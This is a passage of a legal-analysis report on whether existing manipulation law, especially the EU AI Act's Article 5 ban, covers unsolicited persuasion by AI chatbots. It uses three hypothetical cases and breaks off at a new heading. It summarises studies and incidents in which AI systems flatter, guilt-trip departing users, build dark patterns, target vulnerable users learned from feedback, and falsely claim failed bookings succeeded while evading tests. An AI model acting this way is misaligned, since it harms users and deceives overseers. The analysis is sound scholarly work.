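# How existing manipulation law applies to unsolicited persuasion by AI systems

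## The question and three test cases

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on general-purpose AI models, which companies build into many products. People use these systems to look things up, to deal with customer service, and to talk through decisions about money, health and politics. These conversations can change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of this effect with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers had a model argue for one side of a question in public policy, finance or health, and found that it could shift both beliefs and behaviour.

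In that experiment, the researchers gave the model its aim. The legal problem is harder when nobody gives the model an aim. Unsolicited persuasion is an AI system's attempt to change a user's belief or choice when the user did not request the attempt and no company intended it. For instance, a customer-service chatbot might beg a customer to stay when its owner only wanted it to answer questions.

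Several bodies of law might apply, including the EU's AI Act, European and British law on unfair commercial practices, rules against manipulative web design, American consumer protection law, newer statutes on chatbots, and the old private-law doctrine of undue influence. Much of this law developed to deal with people and businesses that wanted something from the person they influenced. Whether it also covers persuasion that nobody planned depends on how each law defines manipulation and whether it requires intent.

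### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as an umbrella term for influence that shapes a person's belief or action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which bypasses or impairs a person's judgment. Under the paper's definition, an AI system's output is manipulative if it meets all three of these conditions: it is likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour; it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the quality or independence of the user's decision-making.

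Deception is manipulation that causes false beliefs, but much manipulation doesn't involve deception. Faraoni's *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (2024) uses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which officials warn people that their chance of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change some habit. The warning may be true, but if the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the word "triple" frightens people far more than the figures would.

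Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A coerced person may think clearly and still have only one acceptable option, whereas manipulation interferes with the person's thinking. El-Sayed and colleagues regarded coercion by AI systems as largely hypothetical, and this report does not discuss it further.

These distinctions are harder to apply in a real conversation, where a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about her body in the same session. Philosophers also disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason (often because the influence is hidden), as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with familiar examples. A theory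 of hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which happen in the open, and a theory of trickery leaves out peer pressure that doesn't trick anybody. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) adds the example of an online service that makes cancelling so tiring that customers give up, even though they can see what it is doing.

The choice of theory matters in practice because, if manipulation is by definition hidden, a warning label is enough to remedy it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that remedy. In this experiment, chatbots running on five leading AI models tried to steer participants towards sponsored products. When the researchers labelled the products as sponsored and warned participants that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% still chose one, only slightly fewer than without the warning.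 When the researchers instead told the models to conceal their persuasive purpose, the share was 40.7%, so open persuasion worked better than hidden persuasion in this setting.

Judging whether a statement is manipulative also requires knowing its context and where the influence came from, because wording alone is not a reliable guide. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which could belong to a manipulative guilt trip or an ordinary conversation.

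Persuasion can also be unwelcome without being manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that she does not want them. This is too much influence, but it does not seem to be manipulation. Some unsolicited persuasion may therefore fall outside a law against manipulation, and this is not obviously a mistake.

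### Two senses of "unsolicited"

Persuasion can be unsolicited because the user did not ask for it, or because no company intended it. The two often come apart.

In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) generated 630 simulated chatbot conversations to study how to detect covert sales tactics. They distinguished product recommendations that the user had requested from those the user had not. A company may still want its chatbot to make a recommendation that the user never requested, as with the sponsored products in the shopping experiment. Some people do request persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of coaching and weight-management services, whose customers sign up because they want to be pushed.

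The EU AI Act distinguishes between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the business or public body that uses the system in its own work, as a bank does when it runs a customer-service chatbot. One company can be both. In these cases, the user is the person talking to the system.

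Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergent Persuasion* that earlier studies mostly dealt with misuse, in which someone instructs a model to persuade. They removed the instruction and counted how often a model argued for a position anyway. This is closer to the legal problem, but such studies are still few. Akbulut and colleagues included a milder condition in which they did not tell the model to use manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive anyone, but even then they gave it a covert goal. Experiments that assign a goal show what a model can do with it, but they show much less about how often a model will start persuading people without one.

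Intention also comes in degrees. Klenk discusses automated A/B testing, in which software shows visitors different versions of a web page and installs the one that performs best. The winning version may contain a dark pattern, a design that deceives, pressures or obstructs users so that they make choices they otherwise would not. The site's owner wanted more sales and so intended to influence customers, but never chose the method and may never have looked at it. The hypothetical cases below avoid this intermediate kind of case because the companies in them wanted no persuasion of any kind.

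### Intent tests and effect tests

A practice meets an intent test only if someone meant to manipulate, deceive or harm, but it can meet an effect test because of what it does or is likely to do, regardless of intent. For unsolicited persuasion, this is probably the most important difference between laws.

Under the definition in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025), a manipulator must intend to change someone's decision, have an incentive to do so, and be able to plausibly deny it. If the companies behind a chatbot did not want it to persuade anyone, they lack this intent, but one could look for intent in the system itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) defines a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This would separate a system that plans its influence from one that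 manipulates incidentally, but a court would have to decide what counts as planning inside a machine, which courts are not used to doing.

Klenk argues that definitions based on an intention to trick people miss manipulation that emerges from a system's automated behaviour. He proposes a definition based on indifference instead, under which an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the wish to show the person good reasons does not explain the choice of method. This definition requires no plan to trick or harm anyone, but it excludes purely accidental influence because the influence must still aim at some goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a related possibility, close to negligence in law, of calling a system manipulative when its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulation.

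Researchers at Google DeepMind have defined manipulation both with and without a requirement of intent. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues set out conditions that concern what an output is likely to do to the user. In 2026, Akbulut and colleagues drew on that work but described manipulation as "deliberately" getting round or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The same chatbot message could be manipulation under the 2024 wording but not under the 2026 wording.

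An effect test does not require finding a purpose, but it does require deciding which effect counts. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. In their view, manipulation always causes harm in the process because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. Harm in the outcome depends on whether the person changes a belief or behaviour, and whether the change is bad for them. In their experiments, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A transcript full of guilt trips is therefore good evidence of an attempt but weaker evidence of an effect. Laws with an effect test also differ in the effect they require. A likely change in a decision may be enough under one law, while another may require a serious injury.

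### Three hypothetical cases

The following cases are hypothetical. Apart from one price in euros, they are not tied to any country, so that European and American law can both apply to the same facts.

In the subscription case, a lonely customer contacts a streaming firm's support chatbot to cancel her subscription. The firm, which is the deployer, has told the chatbot only to answer questions. The chatbot pleads with her not to leave. She gives in and keeps paying 15 euros a month.

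In the medication case, a man asks a general assistant for diet plans. Over several weeks, the assistant also urges him to stop taking a drug his doctor prescribed. He stops and ends up in hospital.

In the election case, a woman asks an assistant to summarise the news. The assistant summarises it but also volunteers arguments for one political party, and she changes her vote.

The man with the diet plans and the woman reading the news both use the provider's own product, with no other business in between. In all three cases, the user did not ask for the persuasion, and neither the provider nor any deployer wanted it.

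The subscription case is about a purchase. The chatbot openly uses emotional pressure on a consumer, who decides to keep paying for a service. Her loss from that decision is small and easy to count. If the chatbot also writes that it will miss her, it arguably deceives her as well.

The medication case involves no purchase when things go wrong, but the injury is grave. It builds up over weeks, so no single message has to look decisive. This case has the closest parallels in real events. Krook mentions a user with an eating disorder who received weight-loss advice from a therapy chatbot, and recounts Belgian press reports from 2023 about a man who killed himself after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow said he would still be alive without those conversations, but he was already in despair about the climate, and it can be hard to separate a system's influence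 from other causes.

In the election case, the user loses no money and suffers no physical harm, and she may be quite content with her new opinion. Her belief has changed, and with it her vote. This is also the case where manipulation is most doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The assistant's arguments might fit that description, since every one of them could be true. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence. The worry is about which facts the assistant selects. The woman wanted a summary of the news and received one party's case along with it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even accurate information might manipulate through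 the choice of what to present.

### Four questions for every law

Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Intent and harm carry over into law fairly directly. Lawyers also have to deal with scope and responsibility, because a practice can fit a definition of manipulation perfectly and still lie outside a particular statute, or have nobody behind it whom a court can hold liable. The same four questions therefore apply to each law:

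1. Does the law cover this conduct? A rule about consumers' purchases, for example, may have no bearing on how someone votes.
2. Does it require intent, and if so, whose? The candidates are the provider, the deployer and, on some theories, the system itself.
3. What effect or harm must follow? Paying for another month, spending time in hospital and changing one's mind about a party are very different results, and a law may recognise only some of them.
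4. Who answers for it? In the subscription case this could be the streaming firm, the company that developed the chatbot, or both. In the other two cases the provider is the only company in direct contact with the user.

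## How AI systems come to persuade without being told to

Like the chatbot in the subscription case, AI models that write web pages often produce persuasive designs without being told to. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four models then ranked near the top (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) generate 1,080 components of online shops, such as shopping carts and sign-up forms. When the instructions mentioned neither the shop's interests nor the customer's, 52.5% of the components contained at least one deceptive design. Forms for cancelling a membership were among the worst, with 81.9% containing at least one across all versions of the instructions. Many of these forms emphasized the benefits customers would lose, and the most extreme had a button to pause the membership but none to cancel it.

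At each stage of development, a model can learn to persuade without being told to. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and it can learn to imitate manipulative writing in that text. They then refine it with examples of good answers and with a reward, a score that determines which answers training makes more likely. Training on human approval at this stage can also teach the model to persuade. Finally, companies build the model into products, compare different versions and keep the ones that perform best. Tuning for engagement and retention can make these products more persuasive, even if nobody intended it.

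*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* described these routes in 2023, when there was little direct evidence for them. It concluded only that nobody could rule out that AI systems were learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Experiments and at least one commercial failure have since added to the evidence, more for some routes than for others.

### Imitating manipulative text

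Language models are trained to continue text that includes advertising, political propaganda and novels whose characters flatter, threaten and beg, so they learn to write such text themselves. When someone in a story says they are leaving, the next line is often a plea to stay, and a chatbot may produce the same line when a customer says she wants to cancel. Developers cannot easily filter this material out of the training data because manipulation is often subtle.

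*Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), which predates Chen's study, shows how a business goal brings out these habits. The researchers asked 20 people to build pages for a fictitious shoe shop with ChatGPT, and excluded sessions in which participants asked for particular design elements or used words such as "force". Six of the 20 first versions contained deceptive designs. Participants then asked ChatGPT, in two rounds, to increase sales or newsletter sign-ups. All 20 final versions contained deceptive designs, five on average and up to nine, including invented customer reviews and false claims of scarcity. ChatGPT never warned participants about them.

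Most of this resembles the A/B testing example, since the shop did want more sales. The condition in Chen's study that comes closer to persuasion nobody wanted is the one where the instructions didn't say whose interests to favour. In that condition, 52.5% of components had deceptive designs. Instructions to favour the business raised the share to 68.3%, while instructions to favour users lowered it only to 46.7%, which was not a statistically significant change.

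Chen and colleagues invited imitation by telling the models to make each component closely resemble a real shop's website, since real shops use dark patterns. Their count also includes fairly mild designs, such as colours that the model had picked to encourage clicks, which made up about a fifth of the instances. The models' deceptive designs differed from those of human designers. In an earlier survey of human-built shops, 91% of deceptive designs relied on social pressure, such as urgent messages about low stock, compared with 14% in the models' work. Some of that gap may come from differences in method, since Chen's team also asked the models to explain their designs and used the answers to find deceptive ones. Imitation could plausibly explain the results of both studies, but neither traced a design back to the training text.

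### Training on human approval

Developers usually want a model to do more than imitate, so they score the answers it writes and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can reflect accuracy, safety and helpfulness, but also whether people liked the answer, which is different from whether they benefited from it.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that people tell a health assistant that they feel better and are thinking of stopping their medicine. The assistant can give a cautious reply, which advises them to ask their doctor first, or a flattering reply, which tells them that they know their own body best and should trust their instincts. The developer counts a thumbs-up as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and no rating as 0. Out of 100 people who receive the cautious reply, 45 give a thumbs-up and 15 a thumbs-down, so its average reward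 is 0.30. The flattering reply gets 60 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, for an average of 0.45. If the assistant gives the flattering reply with probability *p*, its average reward is

0.45*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.30 + 0.15*p*

This grows as *p* grows, so training pushes the assistant towards flattering everyone, even though nobody at the company told it to. The reward also doesn't reflect who later falls ill, because people rate the reply long before they find out.

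*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* says that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. When the reward depends on user ratings, a model can get a better rating either by answering better or by changing the user's mood or beliefs. A model with this incentive may still not learn to manipulate, because training may stop too early or the model may never try the reply that would have been rated higher.

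Users could correct the problem by rating flattering replies lower, but they may not notice the flattery. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted invasions of privacy and obvious bias, but often took flattery and politeness for ordinary chatbot behaviour. Some preferred the manipulative reply even after recognising it as manipulative.

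Even if most users dislike flattery, the assistant may still have an incentive to flatter the few who like it. Suppose 98 out of 100 users rate the cautious reply +0.5 on average and the flattering reply −0.5, while the other two rate the cautious reply −0.5 and the flattering reply +1. The assistant then earns the most total reward by flattering only those two, if it can tell them apart from the rest.

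| What the assistant does | Reward from 98 users | Reward from 2 users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the cautious reply | 49 | −1 | 48 |
| Gives everyone the flattering reply | −49 | 2 | −47 |
| Flatters only the two who reward it | 49 | 2 | 51 |

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this pattern in a real model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training had made its behaviour almost entirely acceptable. They had it talk to simulated users, retrained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, they set only 2% of the simulated users to reward encouragement of harmful acts such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from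 details about their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Another of their settings is closer to unsolicited persuasion. Users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk users out of the trip, though nobody had told it to, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

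Because the researchers compared the same model before and after training, they could attribute the change to the feedback. They could not show how often commercial training contains feedback like this. Their users were simulated, and some were designed to reward harm. They acknowledged that one setting, in which users rated the chatbot after following its harmful advice, was unrealistic. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites some evidence from human users, an experiment in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted their beliefs.

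Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that bear on what a careful company could achieve. They mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, with little effect on the harmful behaviour. They then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) often showed no change. A company could therefore get good results on these tests and still release a manipulative model.

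Approval training explains the hypothetical medication case better than the election case. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to new ones, so an assistant that has earned good ratings for encouraging risky choices might also encourage one that the user never raised. That could produce something like the medication case. In the political conversations, however, the model learned to agree more and more strongly with whatever the user already thought, whereas the woman reading the news in the election case received arguments that changed her vote. A slant in the training text would be a more natural explanation for her case.

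In April 2025, approval training seems to have gone wrong in ChatGPT, a widely used product. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

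The explanation matches what Williams and colleagues had produced in the laboratory, but it is OpenAI's early assessment of its own product. The company blamed a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and described no experiment in its account that removed only the new reward.

### Tuning for engagement and retention

Companies measure how long people stay, how often they return and whether they cancel. They can use these figures as a reward in training, or to choose between finished versions of a product. OpenAI, for example, looks at usage patterns when it tests a new model on a small number of users. A version that pleads with people to stay may win such a comparison even if users dislike the pleading, much as a dark pattern can win an A/B test.

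The best-documented examples come from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot and earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extra purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply. Two of them judged whether each reply was manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. These replies typically made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or suggested that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

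The researchers also tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received a neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages. Those who were told that the chatbot existed only for them and begged not to leave sent 0.93, and those who received a hint that it had one more thing to say sent 3.60.

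Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained these increases. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would count all of these messages as engagement. A reward based on engagement can therefore favour replies that a reward based on approval would penalise.

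The tactics a system learns also depend on the period over which its results are measured. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Begging raised the average rating from about 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, while hinting at something more to say had no significant effect. If people act on such intentions, a system tuned to lengthen each conversation would learn to beg, but one tuned to reduce cancellations over several months might not. Hinting would do well under both measures.

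None of this shows that engagement tuning caused the farewells in the real apps. De Freitas and colleagues list tuning, developers' instructions and side effects of training as possible causes, and leave open whether designers know how common the behaviour is. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid it, but it also differs from the others in purpose and business model. Another possible cause on Character.ai is that members of the public write the characters, and some may want a possessive one.

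### Unwanted or unexamined

A company can have good reason to check whether its product persuades people, even if the company doesn't want it to. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy before the release, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests for new releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Several expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

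The flattery was unwanted, but the company had some warning of it. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had probably helped cause the problem.

Outsiders who see only a product's outputs cannot reconstruct this kind of history. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) put 660 prompts to 14 models and found dark patterns in 48% of the replies on average. The rate was highest, at 79%, for changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it, which is a worry for anyone who asks an assistant to summarise the news. It was 77% for "user retention", which covers attempts to build a false sense of friendship, and 13% for sycophancy.

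Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke such behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary use, and the models are now old. They also tested models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their products. They nevertheless concluded that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. A biased reply is equally consistent with deliberate design and with a bias that the developer never noticed.

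Researchers can learn more from experiments in which they control the instructions or the training. In Chen's study, deceptive designs appeared without any request to favour the business, so the person ordering the page may not have wanted them. Williams and colleagues ran the training themselves, so they could rule out an instruction to manipulate. Neither study can show what a commercial developer knew about its own model or which tests it decided against. Finding that out requires internal records, such as test plans and pre-release discussions. Companies rarely let outside researchers study deployed systems closely, partly because the results might embarrass them. El-Sayed and colleagues note that even people inside a company cannot review the vast number of conversations users have.

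Some theories look for intent in the system itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* took that approach to the word "purposefully" in the draft Act's ban on manipulation, and the European Commission's guidelines on the final Act also address manipulation that a system learns in training. A model's own explanations are weak evidence of such intent, because they may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. Some models in Chen's study explained that they had chosen red to create urgency and boost sales. Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. That reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. But after training, it contained justifications for whatever had earned a high reward.

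As these risks become better known, companies also have a weaker claim that they did not expect them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test models for sycophancy before release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Zinke-Wehlmann's review of 28 studies, published in 2026 in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, concluded that chatbots can behave much like dark patterns even when their designers mean no harm. A developer may still be surprised by a particular plea or piece of advice, but it would struggle to argue that it could not have known to check for such behaviour.

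## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a short list of AI practices, two of which concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation and deception, whoever the victim is. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Neither ban is limited to consumers making purchases, so both could in principle apply to a conversation about medicine or politics.

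Article 5(1)(a) refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and the word "purposefully" seems to exclude unsolicited persuasion that no company intended. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) nevertheless extend the ban to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. But these guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

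### What the ban requires

A practice falls under Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. This means impairing their ability to make an informed decision so appreciably that they decide differently.
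4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to do so.
5. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

Any company that offers a chatbot to people in the EU meets the first condition, even if the chatbot is free and the company is based elsewhere. In the subscription case, both the chatbot's developer and the streaming firm meet it. Research and testing before release are exempt. After release, the Commission expects companies to keep monitoring and updating their systems, so a provider cannot rely on old tests if a later update changes how its chatbot behaves.

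The second condition can be met in three ways. One is the use of subliminal techniques, which fits ordinary text chat badly. These techniques are typically images that flash by too quickly for anyone to notice, or words hidden under other sounds. Krook considers whether a chatbot could instead prime a user, for instance by talking about the afterlife with someone who is already in despair. He expects such a claim to need very strong proof, partly because researchers doubt that subliminal influence works at all.

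The Commission understands a deceptive technique as one that presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A manipulative technique typically exploits a person's biases, psychological weaknesses or situation. It does not have to be hidden, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot control or resist. The pleading in the subscription case is therefore not exempt merely because the customer can see it.

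The Commission bases its reading of the third condition on EU law on unfair commercial practices. An authority must prove only that the technique was likely or able to change someone's decision, not that it did. The authority normally considers how an average member of the affected group would react, but if a system tailors its messages to one person, the authority can consider that person instead. This suits chatbots, which adapt to each user over a long conversation. A minor influence is not enough, though the Commission counts effects on how people form opinions and beliefs.

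The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, but it must be significant, a term the Act does not define. The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, whether it accumulates, whether it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold. An authority can act before any harm occurs if significant harm is reasonably likely.

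### Manipulation that nobody intended

The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative" either. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the phrase to cover techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so. Paragraph 69 applies the ban to systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so", for example because their training data contains many instances of manipulation or because they learned to game human feedback. For the training data example, the Commission cites *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

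Paragraph 69 relies largely on the grammar of Article 5(1)(a), which concerns AI systems that deploy certain techniques, so the system rather than the company may be what deploys them. The Commission makes a similar argument about the "objective" of distorting behaviour, which it says a provider, a deployer or the system itself may pursue. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with implicit objectives, which need not be explicitly programmed.

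Paragraph 69 also makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental". In that case, the system does not count as deploying purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines do not define "incidental". Pleading might count as incidental if a chatbot does it with one customer in 100,000 after a strange exchange, but not if it does it with every third customer because pleading earned a high reward in training. Most real behaviour would be harder to classify, since everything a language model writes results from its training in some way.

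This exception is also odd because it makes the purpose of a technique depend partly on how careful the provider was, and not just on the technique and whoever uses it. Two chatbots could plead with customers in identical words, and only the one with the careless provider would be "purposefully" manipulative. In practice, the Commission has largely replaced a test of purpose with a standard of care. This is close to the negligence-like definition of manipulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions.

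The Commission treats false statements similarly. The ban can apply to a model that has learned to deceive people because deception improves its performance, even if nobody intended it to. But a system that hallucinates, incidentally presenting false information as fact, may fall outside the ban. This is more likely if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is not intended or deployed for sensitive contexts such as health, education and elections. It is hard to say whether a general assistant counts as intended or deployed for such contexts, because many people use it for medical or political advice even if its provider does not offer it for that purpose.

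### Two readings of the Act

Legal commentators disagree about how much of this the Act supports. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate, although it describes the overall threshold as high and partly subjective. It cites the drafting history, in which the Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour and the final text added systems that merely have this effect.

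Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, read the text more strictly. They argue that "purposefully" implies absolute proof of a manipulative purpose, and that the ban's threshold for harm is too high. They expect flattery and slanted framing by language models to escape the ban, because these arise from the way models generate text and respond to users rather than from malicious design. Their discussion of the ban cites the guidelines on harm but does not address paragraph 69. Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, also considers the ban too narrow, but argues that this is because it rests on mistaken assumptions about human rationality and free will.

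Krook calls proof of purposeful manipulation "an exceptionally high bar", but his own reading of the Act is less strict. He argues that the Act treats foreseeable harm as intended harm, so an authority would ask whether the harm resulted from manipulation by an AI system and whether it was reasonably foreseeable. He relies on an explanatory passage in the European Parliament's 2023 draft, not on the final text. The passage also states only that the provider or deployer need not intend significant harm. It leaves open whether they must intend to manipulate, since a company can intend to manipulate its customers without wishing them any harm.

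The wording gives each side some support. Article 5(1)(a) refers to "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so nobody has to intend the distortion. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the ban covers only intentional, subliminal manipulation. But "purposefully" describes the technique, while "effect" describes the distortion, so a purposeful technique can have an unintended effect. For example, a company might deliberately use guilt-inducing farewells to get one more message out of its users, and unintentionally make some of them seriously dependent. The reference to effects therefore does not make "purposefully" redundant, and it would be hard to say what the word adds if it required no purpose of any kind.

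The Act's text favours the Commission's view of whose purpose counts. It says that the AI system "deploys" the technique, and it recognises that a system can have implicit objectives. The most natural reading is probably that the manipulation must serve some objective of the system, such as earning approval or keeping a conversation going, but that no human has to intend it. A strategy that a model learned because users rewarded it, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, could meet this requirement. A manipulative phrase that a model only picked up from its training text might not, even though the Commission names training data as one of its two examples.

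A company could still use the guidelines to argue against this reading. Paragraph 57 recommends interpreting the bans in Article 5 narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and attract the highest fines. Patent cases suggest that courts may also hesitate to attribute a purpose to software, though those cases concerned a different question. Krook notes that patent offices and courts in Europe and the United States have refused to accept an AI system as an inventor, and that a British decision described the system as a highly sophisticated tool.

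The ban may cover deceptive techniques even when they are not purposeful. In the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", "purposefully" could apply to both adjectives or only to "manipulative". The Commission lists deceptive techniques separately, without the adverb, and covers those that have either the objective or the effect of deceiving people. If the Court agrees, an authority would not have to prove purpose to proceed against a chatbot that misled its users. Persuasion that uses only true statements would be harder to bring under the ban.

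### Foreseeable harm and precautions

If the European Commission's reading of the ban prevails, many cases will depend on what harm a company could have foreseen and what it did to prevent it. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that is meant to encourage healthy habits but exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them into dangerous activities, such as intense exercise without rest or water. On this reading, the ban applies if some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem, and the provider has not taken appropriate measures to prevent this. The provider need not have intended the advice or the harm.

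Providers of general-purpose chatbots have a similar duty. In the Commission's view, they must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. They should build in effective and verifiable safeguards where the harm is foreseeable and the measures are feasible and proportionate. Suitable measures include safer design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and clear information for users. Following industry standards and complying with other relevant laws also helps. A provider is not responsible for causes outside the system that it could neither foresee nor control, such as events in a user's own life that make him depressed.

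Krook argues that companies can no longer easily call this kind of harm unforeseeable, because cases such as the death of the Belgian man who talked to Eliza are publicly documented. On the harder question of causation, Krook compares the Belgian case with the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl. Instagram and Pinterest had recommended her more than 20,000 images and videos about depression and self-harm, some of which she had not asked for. The coroner found that this contributed to her death.

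Krook treats the inquest as a precedent for the idea that content can cause harm cumulatively when no single item would have been enough. The inquest shows that an official investigation can reach this conclusion, but a British coroner's conclusion does not bind an authority or court applying the AI Act. The inquest also did not have to decide whether the algorithms had acted purposefully.

It is less clear which precautions are good enough. The Commission considers that telling users they are talking to an AI system can reduce the risk of deception. But Krook cites a Meta-funded study in which people were more likely to trust an application when they knew it used AI. After the Belgian man's death, the company behind Eliza added a notice that directed users to support services when a conversation became unsafe. A newspaper found that the chatbot still recommended forms of self-harm before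 showing the notice.

Testing for manipulation before release seems more promising, though Williams and colleagues found that standard tests often miss it. Under the guidelines, a provider that had followed normal industry practice would still have a reasonable defence, which may be fair to the provider but would not make its users safer.

### Lawful persuasion

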